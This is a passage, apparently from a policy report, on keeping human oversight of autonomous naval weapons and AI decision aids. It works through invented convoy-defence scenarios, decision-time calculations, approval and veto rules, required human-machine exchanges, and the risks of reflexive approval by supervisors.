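1. Start at approval for any function that could kill people or destroy property.
2. Calculate whether a person has time to approve. If so, keep approval.
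3. If not, ask whether the setting is predictable enough to describe the permitted targets beforehand. If it is, use a veto where a person has time to stop the action, and advance limits where nobody does.
4. If the setting is not predictable enough, withhold the function there and change the plan.

Starting each function at the approval level is stricter than American policy, which does not require a human in the loop. A staff under pressure will want to skip the last step. A shortage of time explains why a navy would like a machine to act alone, but it is not evidence that the machine will act well.

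The result for the invented task group might look like this:

| Function | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate (Nation B's vessels) | Advance limits on route and speed; the supervisor can take over while the link works | A vessel that waits for orders over a dead link may cause the collision that the supervisor is there to prevent |
| Detect (radar and Nation C's drones) | Advance limits on the search area | A false report does no harm until someone acts on it |
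| Classify | Advice | An error here misleads every later step |
| Nominate a target | Advice | The choice depends on orders, surroundings and likely harm to civilians |
| Engage boats and slow drones | Approval | The action is irreversible and there is time to check |
| Engage a missile at 300 m/s | Approval | A person has about 46 seconds |
| Engage a missile at 900 m/s | Advance limits, plus a veto if the crew can destroy the interceptor in flight | A person has under 2 seconds |
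| Engage after Nation B's link fails | Function withheld | Nobody can approve the shot or stop it |
| Assess damage | Advice | A wrong "destroyed" leaves a threat; a wrong "still active" invites a needless second attack |

Automatic fire at a fast missile has to classify and nominate by itself as well, so the advice rows apply to everything else.

### How much time a person has

The two missile rows rest on a short calculation of the decision window, the time that remains for a person after the machinery has taken its share:

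decision window = (detection range − interception range) ÷ missile speed − processing time − interception range ÷ interceptor speed

Suppose the frigate detects a missile at 25 km and must hit it no closer than 5 km. The ship's sensors and software need 15 seconds to form a track and work out a shot, and its interceptor flies at 900 m/s. These figures are invented.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
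|---|---|---|
| Time to fly from 25 km to 5 km | 66.7 s | 22.2 s |
| Processing | 15 s | 15 s |
| Interceptor's flight to 5 km | 5.6 s | 5.6 s |
| Left for a person | About 46 s | Under 2 s |

The second missile is three times as fast as the first but leaves less than a twenty-fifth as much time. Processing and the interceptor's flight take about 20 seconds in both cases, which is nearly all the time available against the second missile.

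An officer with 46 seconds can look at the track, check it against known air traffic and approve the shot, but an officer with under two seconds can at best react to an alarm. Requiring approval in that time would in practice forbid the shot. The policy could still allow a veto, though *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, notes from earlier research that time pressure may make military oversight more formal than meaningful. A veto is more realistic if the crew can destroy the interceptor in flight, because the 5.6-second flight gives the officer about seven seconds in all. Otherwise, the real human decision is whether to switch on automatic mode, and the policy should treat it as such.

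The formula can also give a captain speed thresholds. If trials showed that officers need 15 seconds to approve and 5 to veto (again, invented figures), approval would work against missiles slower than about 560 m/s and a veto would work up to about 780 m/s. Anything faster would need limits set in advance. Airliners cruise at roughly 250 m/s, close to the slower missile's speed, and none in service flies at anything near 900 m/s, so an officer has time to check in the cases where a civilian aircraft is most likely to be mistaken for a missile.

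The time available could be shorter than 46 seconds. If four missiles arrive together and one officer approves each shot in turn, the officer has under 12 seconds for each decision. If the captain wants time for a second shot after a miss, the first interception might have to take place at 10 km, which cuts the window to about 24 seconds.

A navy that wants more human judgment can also lengthen the decision window with better sensors and faster software. If one of Nation C's drones spots the 900 m/s missile at 40 km, and the frigate can use its track, the officer has about 18 seconds and approval is possible again. Even without the drone, cutting the processing time from 15 seconds to 5 would give the officer nearly 12 seconds. A staff should identify what limits the time available before accepting that there is none for human approval.

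### Setting limits in advance

Officers who set limits in advance, rather than approving each target as it appears, must decide whether anything that fits a description in a certain place and period would be a proper target. For example, an order might allow the frigate to fire automatically between 06:00 and 06:40 at objects approaching the convoy faster than 780 m/s within a given arc, using at most eight interceptors (all figures are invented). The speed threshold replaces an officer's assessment of the track, the arc keeps the shots away from known air routes, and the expiry time means that someone has to decide again. The order relies on the assumption that nearly everything that fits the description is hostile.

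Directive 3000.09 supports such limits, since a weapon that can't keep within them must break off the engagement or get input from its operator. When a missile is two seconds away or the radio link is dead, the operator can't respond in time, so engineers have to build the weapon to break off, which is the only way left to comply.

A weapon that may attack any target of a given type within a set area is autonomous by the US definition, however small the area, because the Department of Defense does not count a target type as a specific target group. Limiting a weapon by target type may therefore mean that it needs senior approval.

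Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a formal document, the advance control directive, in which a commander would authorise a system's actions beforehand for periods when nobody can usefully intervene. She models it on the advance care directives in which patients record which treatments they would accept once they can no longer decide. The action may be too fast for a person, as in missile defence, or so slow that an operator's attention lapses, as when an underwater vehicle crosses deep ocean at a few knots.

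The preparation matters more than the signature. Commanders would rehearse in simulation, with fast missions slowed down until they could follow each decision and slow ones speeded up until the pattern became visible. Lawyers, engineers and people with operational experience would work through the scenarios with them and adjust the limits. The finished document would describe:

- the system and its weaknesses;
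- the terrain, weather and other conditions that it assumes;
- the missions and settings that it authorises;
- the legal obligations that apply;
- the commander's goals and tolerance of risk;
- which behaviour the manufacturer answers for and which the commander does;
- safety procedures;
- how to recover a damaged platform;
- what the system records for later review.

Devitt leaves the details to each country. She also wants commanders to plan for what a system will not do. Her example is an autonomous vessel that passes a stranded boat and could help only by revealing its position. One of Nation B's vessels could easily meet survivors in the strait, and an order that dealt only with targets would not cover whether to help them.

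Devitt acknowledges much evidence that advance care directives in medicine often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes in ways nobody foresaw. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, won't change its mind and can be confined to a small set of actions. This is only half convincing, because unforeseen circumstances are a large part of why medical directives fail, and a machine that cannot depart from its instructions would cope with them less well. Advance control directives look most promising for narrow tasks such as missile defence, but the medical evidence is discouraging for tasks such as a month of patrolling among fishing fleets.

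### When an approved group scatters

A commander's approval of an attack can be out of date by the time the weapon arrives, as in Just Security's example of tanks that scatter. If the strike is then unlawful, it may be unclear whether the commander is responsible.

This can happen quickly at sea. In an invented example, an officer approves an attack on six boats moving together at 15 m/s (about 30 knots), and the boats then scatter. After two minutes, each boat is somewhere within 1.8 km of the starting point, a circle of about 10 square kilometres. After twenty minutes, the radius is 18 km and the area is about 1,000 square kilometres. If there is one fishing boat for every 10 square kilometres, the circle now contains about a hundred of them instead of one. The shores of the strait would reduce the search area, but they would also crowd the fishing boats together.

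A sensible rule is that the officer's approval should last only while the sensors track each boat without a break. During that time, each boat is still a target that the officer selected. Once a track breaks, the weapon has to look for boats that resemble the approved ones, which means it is selecting targets by type. Oversight has then shifted from approval to limits set in advance, although nobody authorised the change.

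The officer also judged the surroundings, so unbroken tracking isn't quite enough. A boat that was alone in open water may now be beside a ferry, or its crew may be trying to surrender. The approval should therefore lapse after a set time, or sooner if an unidentified vessel comes within a set distance.

An enemy could exploit this rule by scattering its boats to stop the attack, but if the link still works, an officer who needs ten seconds per boat can approve all six again in a minute. If a commander expects the boats to scatter where the link will fail, the commander should seek authority for advance limits beforehand. A missile that nobody can recall needs a stricter rule before launch. At 300 m/s, it takes 67 seconds to fly 20 km, and a boat can move a kilometre in that time. If the seeker could lock on to someone else within that kilometre, the crew should hold fire or get closer.

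### Changing the level during a mission

Crews can learn a table of fixed oversight levels and testers can check it, but a level that was right at the start of a mission may become dangerous when fog comes down, jamming starts or a ferry leaves port early. The usual solution is adjustable autonomy, in which the level changes during the mission. This raises the questions of who may change the level, what triggers a change, and how the level returns to its original setting.

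Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, built a mathematical model in which an AI system's authority rises with trust and shared awareness and falls with uncertainty. In their example, authority changes at this rate:

0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

In one simulation, a planner and an AI aid spent an hour weighing the military value of a cyberattack on an air-defence network against the harm to civilians. For the first half-hour, they learned from each other and the aid's authority rose gradually. Then trust collapsed faster than the controls could reduce the aid's authority smoothly, and it lost that authority abruptly. Because the inputs were assumed, the simulation shows how adjusting authority this way could go wrong, but not how often it does in real teams.

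The equation also has a flaw that a policy could easily copy. According to the paper, authority must fall whenever uncertainty spikes, but at the starting values for trust and shared awareness, it would keep rising even in complete uncertainty. Trust starts at 0.40 and shared awareness at 0.25, and together they add about 0.27. The uncertainty term can subtract at most 0.25, assuming that uncertainty runs from 0 to 1. The model limits authority in other ways, such as when the operator is overloaded, but a written trigger for uncertainty should work by itself, however much the crew trusts the system.

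*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a commander give the machine a purpose, limits and an end state, as an officer would with a trusted subordinate, instead of a list of authorised actions. The machine then works out how to reach that end state. The paper credits Devitt with the term in its title but uses it differently. In its fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, and to notify him with a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7%. The vehicle's message to the commander doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without a reply, and he approves when he hears of it.

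So uncertainty reduces the machine's authority in one scheme, while a lost link increases it in the other, and each approach suits a different function. If an ambulance stops to wait, its passenger may die, whereas a detour is unlikely to hurt anyone. If an armed vessel fires while out of contact, it may kill strangers. Holding fire will often do less harm, though not if the vessel is a tanker's only defence. A lost link should therefore give Nation B's vessels more freedom to steer and less to shoot. Policy drafters should also avoid the gap in the commander's order, which required a message but left unclear whether the vehicle had to wait for the answer.

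A set of rules for the task group might read as follows, with every figure invented:

| Trigger | Change | Who makes it | How the level returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence warns of a fast-missile attack | The frigate's automatic mode goes on, within advance limits | The captain or a named deputy | The mode lapses after 40 minutes unless the captain renews it |
| A vessel's link is silent for 10 seconds | The vessel may not start an engagement; it steers itself | The vessel's software | The link holds for 60 seconds and the supervisor checks the vessel's position and weapons before taking over |
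| An unidentified craft comes within 500 m of an approved target | The approval lapses | The software or any supervisor | An officer looks again and approves afresh |

The table deliberately makes it harder to increase the machine's freedom to use force than to reduce it. Software or a junior supervisor can reduce it, but only a named officer can increase it, and the increase expires automatically. The 60-second wait stops a weak communications link from repeatedly switching the vessel between modes. Reducing the machine's freedom also has risks, because an officer who suddenly receives six approval requests during a missile attack may not manage any of them. Unless someone orders a ceasefire, a change on the frigate should apply only to new tracks, not to engagements already under way.

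Losing the link also matters under American policy, which exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior review when they defend uncrewed vessels against materiel targets. A vessel that nobody can reach has no supervisor, so it would probably fall outside the exemption if it kept firing. Commanders may not use weapons beyond the exemptions without specific approval.

Staffs should also watch for timers. Some designers may propose a system that requests approval and then fires if nobody answers within 30 seconds. The policy should classify this arrangement as a veto.

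### Speed and human judgment

There are some strong arguments for letting machines act faster than people can follow. Hepworth and colleagues argue that direct human control gives up the advantage that forces buy these systems for, and that an enemy will attack the radio links this control depends on. The Congressional Research Service similarly reports a belief that autonomous weapons would allow operations where communications are poor or absent. A force that requires human approval for every action may lose a ship to a missile that leaves two seconds to decide, so policy should also consider the safety of the sailors on board.

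CSIS also considers losses of life and equipment. After Iran shot down an American F-15E on 2 April 2026, the rescue of its two crew involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. CSIS concludes that forces should move people away from the fighting, first to remote stations and eventually from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The example supports the move to remote stations far better than the move to "on the loop", because an officer who approves shots from a remote station is as safe as one who only watches.

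In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that it would be a mistake to let machines decide when to fire in close combat, even though he once made that decision wrongly himself. In 2009 he led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan and authorised fire after radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to enemy fighters at one spot. The fire wounded two Rangers. In close combat a soldier has to infer what a figure in a window intends, and Ramos argues that software which compares pixels with learned patterns can't do this, however much data it has.

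A critic could fairly draw the opposite lesson from the story, since human judgment failed. Ramos partly agrees. He thinks an AI system that flagged contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome. That supports using AI to advise people, but it does not show whether a machine deciding alone would have done better or worse. He also concedes that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean and structured airspace. This applies quite well to the frigate's missile defence, but much less to the strait's surface, where there are ferries, fishing boats and smugglers.

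Some objections don't depend on error rates. *Beyond Killer Robots* describes an ethical tradition in which it is improper to delegate a decision to kill to a machine, even an accurate one. This objection has little force against intercepting a missile, which has nobody aboard, but a great deal against automatic fire at crewed boats. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that several states at UN talks in March pressed for binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

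The two cases therefore conflict less often than one would expect from the debate, because the fastest targets tend to be machines and the targets with people in them tend to be slow. Even a mass attack by small boats may leave time for a human to decide on each target. In an invented example, twenty boats approaching at 15 m/s take almost nine minutes to close from 10 km to 2 km, which gives about 26 seconds per boat, before subtracting the time needed for processing and weapon flight. The harder problem is that some of the boats may be uncrewed and full of explosives while others carry people, and at 10 km they may look the same.

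## Specifying what people and AI systems must tell and ask each other

A policy specifies required interactions, which are compulsory exchanges between a person and an AI system that a tester can check. For example, an officer deciding whether a boat 10 km away has people in it depends on the vessel watching the boat. That vessel must send a picture, show how certain its classification is, and hold fire until the officer answers. The policy supplies these details because an oversight level such as approval does not include them.

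### The interface duties in the US directive

The Department of Defense requires the interface of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by clearly indicating which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.

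The services must design every covered weapon to meet these duties. If a weapon needs senior review, officials check its interface again before fielding. The frigate's automatic mode is probably exempt from that review, so the navy that buys it may be the only body that checks its interface.

"Clear" and "transparent" have no pass mark. A staff can turn each duty into a statement that a trial could prove false (all figures are invented):

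| Duty | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Division of actions | After three seconds at the console, 19 of 20 trained supervisors can state correctly whether the vessel may fire without a further order |
| Status feedback | The console shows a change of mode, a failed sensor or a lost link within two seconds |
| Activation and deactivation | A trained supervisor can switch off automatic fire within three seconds from any screen, and the console shows that the vessel has obeyed, not merely that the order went out |

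The directive requires the Pentagon's research chief to oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for the non-AI elements of these weapons, and to work with the department's AI chief on similar requirements for the AI ethical principles. It is debatable which task covers how targeting software conveys uncertainty to an operator, so a weapons programme shouldn't wait for either. *Concept for an Aeronautical Design Standard (ADS)* (2020), a proposal for military aircraft, offers a usable format. It divides autonomous work into task elements and gives each an objective, a description and performance standards.

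### Turning teamwork into requirements

Roboticists have had the same difficulty with the word "teamwork", which is too abstract to build from. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, start from the points where a person and a robot depend on each other and work out what each needs from the other. They sort those needs under three properties:

- Observability: each member makes the relevant parts of its status, and of what it knows about the team, task and surroundings, visible to the others.
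- Predictability: each member's actions are predictable enough for the others to rely on when they plan their own.
- Directability: each member can direct the others and take direction from them, through orders but also through warnings and suggestions.

A field study that Johnson and colleagues cite shows failures in all three. Scientists working with a robot in a desert could not watch it carry out their commands, so they lacked the context to resolve problems. They were also unsure why it had made certain decisions and had no authority over actions that only the robot could perform.

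The method's main tool is an interdependence analysis table. The designer breaks a job into small tasks and lists the knowledge, skills and resources each one requires. The designer then treats one team member as the performer and the others as supporters, and rates each by colour. For a performer, green means able to do the task alone, yellow means not fully reliable, orange means some ability but not enough, and red means no ability. For a supporter, red means unable to help, orange means the performer can't do the task without the help, yellow means the help would make the result more reliable, and green means it would make the work more efficient. The designer then repeats the exercise with a different performer.

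Here is an invented extract for one of Nation B's vessels, with the vessel as performer:

| Task | Vessel | Supervisor | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an unbroken track on one boat | Green | Red | The vessel reports a broken track at once |
| Classify the boat at 4 km | Yellow | Yellow | The vessel sends its image and its confidence; the supervisor can correct the label |
| Recognise an attempt to surrender | Orange | Orange | The vessel waits for the supervisor's answer before it fires |
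| Plan the approach | Green | Green | The vessel displays its route; the supervisor may propose another |

The supervisor can't help with tracking but still needs the report in the first row, because the approval depends on the track. Orange marks what Johnson and colleagues call a hard dependency, where the job can't go ahead without the help. In a soft dependency, the help only improves the result. A policy can reasonably require the exchanges for hard dependencies and leave most soft ones to designers and crews. Warnings are an exception, because they count as soft but may save the ship.

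Solving one dependency often creates another. A blind person with a guide dog can find the way but now has to direct the dog. Similarly, a vessel that waits for approval depends on its radio link, so the policy needs a rule for when that link fails. Johnson and colleagues want people and AI systems to share only enough information to support the chosen relationships, since too much can be as harmful as too little.

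The evidence for coactive design comes from robots built for disaster response. The institute that developed the method used it in a virtual robotics contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and finished first of 26 teams. Engineers still use it, as in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026). But one team's win doesn't show how much was due to the method and how much to the engineers' skill, and no enemy was trying to deceive the robots.

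*Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) offers a stricter way to check that an exchange matters. It counts two actions by different team members as interdependent if the first makes true something that the second needs:

add(earlier action) ⊆ pre(later action)

Here "add" is the set of facts that an action makes true, and "pre" is the set of facts that must be true before an action can happen. If the vessel's software can fire whether or not an approval exists, the approval is not in the "pre" set for firing, and the supervisor's button has no effect on whether the software can fire. The paper also excludes loops, such as one agent handing an onion to another and getting it back unchanged. A staff could use that rule to cut exchanges in which a report passes between consoles and nobody adds anything.

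### Standards that bind suppliers

Human-engineering standards, which set rules for displays, controls and alarms, can bind the company that builds the console once a contract cites them, whereas a staff paper can't. The main American one is MIL-STD-1472, *Human Engineering* (2020). A commercial catalogue still listed its Revision H as current in June 2026. An undated text of the standard, *Design Criteria Standard, Human Engineering*, requires systems to give feedback that confirms and verifies what users enter, provide information on their mode and availability at all times, and respond consistently and perceptibly to every input. A drafter should check that wording against Revision H before copying it into a contract.

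Britain's counterpart is the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-251, *Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2021), now in its second issue. Its requirements are already written as terms between the ministry as buyer and a supplier. The ministry's companion guidance, JSP 912, also titled *Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2024), adds that nothing in it should discourage "the application of sheer common sense".

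A navy could borrow some wording from civil aviation. *Automation*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recommends that an automated system keep its user informed of its mode, intent, function and output, report its own failures, and allow manual override. It uses the stronger word "shall" for one rule, that automation must not remove the user from command.

References to standards go out of date. The design rules of DASA, Australia's military aviation safety authority, accept aircraft that satisfy MIL-STD-1472G or Britain's Def Stan 00-25. Revision H has replaced MIL-STD-1472G, and a British timeline published by the engineering society INCOSE (2016) shows successors to Def Stan 00-25 in 2008 and 2015. A contract should therefore name an edition and a person who checks it each year. Citing "the latest edition" would keep the reference current, but it would commit a supplier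 to requirements that have not been written yet.

### The compulsory exchanges

Ten exchanges cover most of what the task group needs. All the times in them are invented.

**Statement of intent.** Before it acts, the AI system shows what it will do next, to which object, and when. For steering, a line on a chart may be enough. NASA researchers cited by the National Academies want people and AI systems to tell each other their goals and reasons, so the supervisor should also enter the task's purpose. If the purpose is to stay with a tanker, the vessel can then flag an order that would take it away from the tanker.

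**Evidence and uncertainty.** A display that shows a score of 0.94 should specify whether this is the probability that an object is a boat, that it is hostile, or that it resembles boats in the training data. It should also show which sensors support that claim, how old the newest data are, and what else the object might be. The National Academies warn that people making life-and-death decisions need to understand the model in real time, and that a computer scientist's later examination of it is no substitute. Explanations should be short enough to read before the decision is due, since an operator with 46 seconds to decide cannot use one that takes a minute to read.

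A "yes" over the radio is dangerous if two requests to fire are open. The supervisor's confirmation should include the target's track number, and the vessel should fire only if that number matches the one in its request.

An **alert** tells a person about something they did not ask about, such as a failed sensor or a ferry leaving port early. The policy should list the events that justify an interruption, because a person who gets forty alerts an hour will miss the important one. If nobody acknowledges an alert within ten seconds, the system should send it to a second person.

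A supervisor who rejects a vessel's request should pick a reason from a short list. The vessel may ask again after "not now" but not after "wrong object". Likewise, if a vessel can't carry out an order because the target has left the permitted area, it must report which limit stopped it.

When the mode changes, every console shows the old mode, the new mode, who ordered the change and when it expires. A supervisor who missed the change should be able to find it without asking anyone.

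**Handover between people.** At the end of a watch, the outgoing supervisor goes through each vessel's mode, its open requests and any live approvals. The incoming supervisor reads these back, and the outgoing supervisor keeps control until the incoming one accepts it. Live approvals should lapse at the handover, since the incoming supervisor has not judged those targets.

The **stop command** should be the simplest exchange, with one control in the same place on every console and no confirmation prompt. The vessel acknowledges the command on receipt and again when the weapon is safe. The policy must specify which functions stop, because ceasing fire is almost always safe, but a vessel that also cuts its engines in a traffic lane becomes a hazard.

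The US directive lists degraded communications among the causes of failure but prescribes no specific behaviour for a lost link. Under the rules already drafted, Nation B's vessels may not start an engagement once the link has been silent for ten seconds. The rules should also require the console to show the age of old data, because a frozen picture of an empty sea looks just like a live one.

The record should let an investigator reconstruct what the supervisor saw, which may differ from what the software calculated. It should include the screen contents, the sensor data, the software version, and the times each message was sent and received. A second copy should be kept off the vessel in case it sinks.

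### A complete requirement

The following requirement, with invented figures, covers approval for one of Nation B's vessels to engage a boat.

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Start | A supervisor has nominated the boat, and the vessel has an unbroken track and a possible shot |
| Display | Live image and its age; track number, range, course and speed; sensors behind the classification; confidence and the likeliest alternative; every craft within 1,000 m of the boat; weapon to be used; seconds left to decide |
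| Who confirms | The named supervisor on watch. If an unidentified craft is between 500 m and 1,000 m from the boat, a second officer must also approve. If one is closer, the vessel may not request approval |
| How | The supervisor enters the last two digits of the track number and presses "approve" |
| Time to answer | 45 seconds from the request |
| Silence | The vessel holds fire, keeps tracking and alerts the second officer. A reply that never arrives, or arrives late, counts as silence |
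| Scope of the approval | One boat, one engagement, 30 seconds. It lapses earlier if the track breaks, an unidentified craft comes within 500 m, or the link is silent for 10 seconds |
| Stop | Either officer can cancel until the weapon leaves the vessel |
| Log | Everything displayed, both officers' identities, each answer and its time, any reason for refusal, link status, software version, and the result |

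A tester can try to make the system violate each requirement. For instance, if the tester cuts the link five seconds after an approval, the system should not fire once the link has been silent for ten seconds.

The time limits need to be checked together. A boat moving at 15 m/s covers 675 m while the request is open and another 450 m while the approval is valid, so the boat could be more than a kilometre from where the supervisor first saw it. The vessel therefore has to check the surroundings again immediately before firing. An approval's age also matters if messages arrive late. The simplest solution is for the vessel to stamp each request with its own clock time and for the reply to carry the same stamp. The vessel can then calculate the reply's age even if its clock and the console's differ.

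### What silence means

Robotics has working examples of both defaults. Johnson and colleagues describe a navigating robot whose default was to proceed. It asked a person questions such as "Are these rocks?" and decided for itself if no answer came in time. The walking robot in *A Fast, Autonomous, Bipedal Walking Behavior over Rapid Regions* (2022) takes no action by default. It stops for review after planning its path and again after planning its footsteps. The operator previews each plan and approves or rejects it, and a rejection sends the robot back to plan again.

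Defaulting to "proceed" when a supervisor doesn't answer makes the person's input optional, which suits steering better than shooting. For shooting, a default of "no action" also gives a better record, because the vessel can't fire without an answer and every shot therefore has a named approver. If the vessel may fire after 45 seconds of silence, nobody can tell from the log whether the supervisor agreed, had left the console or never received the request.

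An enemy can exploit either rule by jamming communications. A vessel that must wait for approval is then disarmed, which is serious if a tanker depends on it. If the vessel proceeds by default, jamming cuts off the only person who could stop it from shooting at a fishing boat, and an enemy might want that to happen. A navy can reduce the first danger by placing a crewed ship within range of the tanker, but it is harder to see what would reduce the second.

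### Several AI agents and one command team

These requirements assume one supervisor and one system at a time. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, studied an arrangement with more participants in its Intelligent Ship project, which aimed to improve decisions rather than reduce crew sizes. *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2* (command and control), written at Dstl by Tate and Cooke (2024), reviews the project.

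In the first of the project's three phases, suppliers built AI agents for separate naval jobs, along with a shared test environment where the agents could exchange data. In the second, Dstl's military advisers worked with the connected agents in a naval scenario while researchers assessed trust, usability and situational awareness. The third phase produced a design for an air-defence team, including the people's roles, that was not based on the Royal Navy's existing ranks and posts.

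Connecting the agents had uses that their developers had not planned. An agent that predicted how damage would affect the ship could send its predictions to other agents to limit what they proposed. A navigation agent could balance avoiding a collision against turning the ship to give a weapon a clear line of fire, within the power a third agent reported as available.

Connected agents also produce conflicting proposals. To resolve them in an explainable way, the project tried an arbitration agent trained by trial and error with rewards. Tate and Cooke describe later designs with arbitration at several levels. They also considered simpler methods, such as fixed rules, where those suited the decision better, and proposed a "manager" agent to distribute tasks, help people keep control and apply ethical limits. Arbitration reduces the number of proposals an officer has to read, but it can also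 hide a disagreement the officer should know about. If one agent proposes turning towards a threat and another predicts a collision, the display should show the rejected option and why it was rejected.

The most useful finding for a drafter is that operators' trust and awareness suffered when they could not tell whether an agent had no answer or was still calculating. Requiring three distinct displays ("working", "no answer" and "failed") would be a simple way to address this. Tate and Cooke also call for a clear policy on how and when the level of automation changes, so that operators always know their part in a decision.

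The tests were qualitative and used no realistic data, so they can't show how much any of these features improves decisions. They are better evidence of what confuses operators, because a problem that appears with clean data will probably persist with noisy data.

### Conversational AI and agents in command staffs

Military headquarters are adopting more open-ended AI. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, a project to bring AI agents into campaign planning, and in December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, which gives its personnel access to commercial chatbots. Such systems are much more common than published guidance on how a staff should question them.

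The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, tried to fill part of that gap in 2026. Its article describes a commander who receives a target recommendation from an ally's AI model at 02:47, with a confidence of 0.94 and ninety seconds to decide. The legal officer has thirty of those seconds. No procedure exists, so the commander invents one. The article offers five drafts for units to adapt:

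- Call and response: the operator states the recommendation, its confidence, the model's identity and a flag for the data's origin, and the commander acknowledges each by name.
- Bias flag: a tag marks recommendations with doubtful training data, an allied source or a recently updated model. It doesn't stop the strike, but it changes the paperwork and can trigger a review.
- Second pair of eyes: a second authority must agree above a set threshold, such as the expected civilian harm.
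- Legal script: the legal officer runs through five questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.
- Review after the strike: the unit records the model, its confidence, the checks made and any flags.

The call and response is the strongest of these because it forces someone to find out which model produced the recommendation. Others would need adjustment. Asking five questions in thirty seconds leaves six seconds for each question and answer. In a coalition, most recommendations may come from an ally, so the flag would almost always be up and would soon stop being informative. The Cove presents the drafts as prompts for trials, not as tested procedures.

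A chatbot needs further rules because it can report a guess as fluently as a confirmed sighting. A sensible policy would require it to link each factual claim to its source report and to state its confidence and any missing information in fixed fields. When an officer gives an order in ordinary language, the system should restate it for the officer's approval in a short form listing who does what, where, until when, and what happens if no answer comes. The last field would have supplied the instruction missing from the order given to the uncrewed ambulance.

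Agents that can act need an oversight level for each action, as ships do for each function. The officer should be able to see whether an agent is about to give advice, such as a draft order, or take an action, such as sending the order or redirecting one of Nation C's drones. If several agents pass work along a chain, each must also pass on the uncertainty in the original report. Otherwise "possibly a fast boat" can easily become "fast boat" in one summary and "attack craft" in the next.

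### When confirmation becomes a reflex

Critics of compulsory exchanges argue, with good reason, that the exchanges take time and that people stop thinking about them. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) warns that interdependence can give operators too much to process in the time available. It also describes a team whose members don't trust the system and do extra work to check it.

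Automatic approval is harder to measure in war. The Cove cites press reports that Israeli personnel approved targets recommended by an AI system called Lavender after about twenty seconds. The Israeli military called the reported figures "baseless in fact" and said its systems aid human analysis. We can't tell from this case how often approval becomes automatic, but controlled experiments on over-trust make the concern reasonable.

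A staff can calculate whether a required exchange fits in the time available. The National Academies suggest dividing the time an AI system needs to resolve an uncertainty by the time available, and keeping the result well below 1. The same ratio works for confirmations. If a spoken call and response takes 15 seconds (an invented figure), one missile with a 46-second window gives a ratio of about 0.3. Confirming four missiles that arrive together takes 60 seconds, a ratio of 1.3, so the crew can't finish in time and will skip the procedure. The policy should provide a shorter exchange for that case so that the crew doesn't have to improvise one.

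Asking for fewer confirmations helps with both problems. The developers of the walking robot had a person review every plan while they were still finding faults, and later let the robot replan continuously, with the operator stepping in when needed. A navy could likewise relax its checks on steering as it gains experience. It should keep the check before firing, because a shot that hits a ferry cannot be undone.

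The remaining confirmations should require some thought. Typing two digits of a track number makes the supervisor look at the right target, although with practice people will learn to copy the digits without looking at the picture. A stronger check is to have the supervisor classify the boat before the software shows its label. This takes several seconds and works only if the supervisor has a clear enough image to classify the boat.

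The log can show signs that a supervisor is approving requests by reflex. If a supervisor has approved all 200 requests, half of them in under two seconds, the software may have been right every time, or the supervisor may have stopped looking. The log can't show which, but instructors can find out in an exercise by inserting a few requests that any attentive officer would refuse.

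## Staffing and training people to supervise AI

A supervisor who approves requests by reflex has very little control. Diplomats at UN talks on autonomous weapons call this "nominal human control". *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, describes it as the risk that a force includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy, even though that person has too little time, understanding or power to change what the system does. Such a person may also become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for an accident.

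The policy also has to specify how many vessels each supervisor watches and for how long, what training supervisors need first, and how free they are to refuse, so that their control is not merely nominal.

### How control becomes nominal

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, for example by approving a shot at a fishing boat that the software has labelled an attack craft. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software raised no alarm. A rule requiring human approval guards only against errors of commission, because a boat the software has missed never triggers an approval request.

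A better aid may not remove the bias. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* points out that systems that reduce people's mental load also encourage them to let the system judge for them.

Supervisors' attention can fade even when they don't trust the machine too much. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. His task was deliberately dull, but watching four vessels follow a convoy through an empty sea at night is dull too. The same watch can also overload a supervisor, for example if six requests arrive in a minute after three quiet hours.

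People also lose skills they don't use. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), discusses the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot shut off after the aircraft's speed readings became inconsistent, and the crew then stalled the plane, which automation normally prevents. Analysts worried that protective automation had eroded pilots' ability to fly without it.

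Finally, a supervisor may be responsible for a result they have no power to change. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from a US advocacy group, argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems rather than operator problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. That is true of a console that gives the supervisor two seconds to veto an action, because training can't teach people to decide faster than they can read. But the paper understates how differently two forces can use similar systems.

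### The Patriot and Aegis cases

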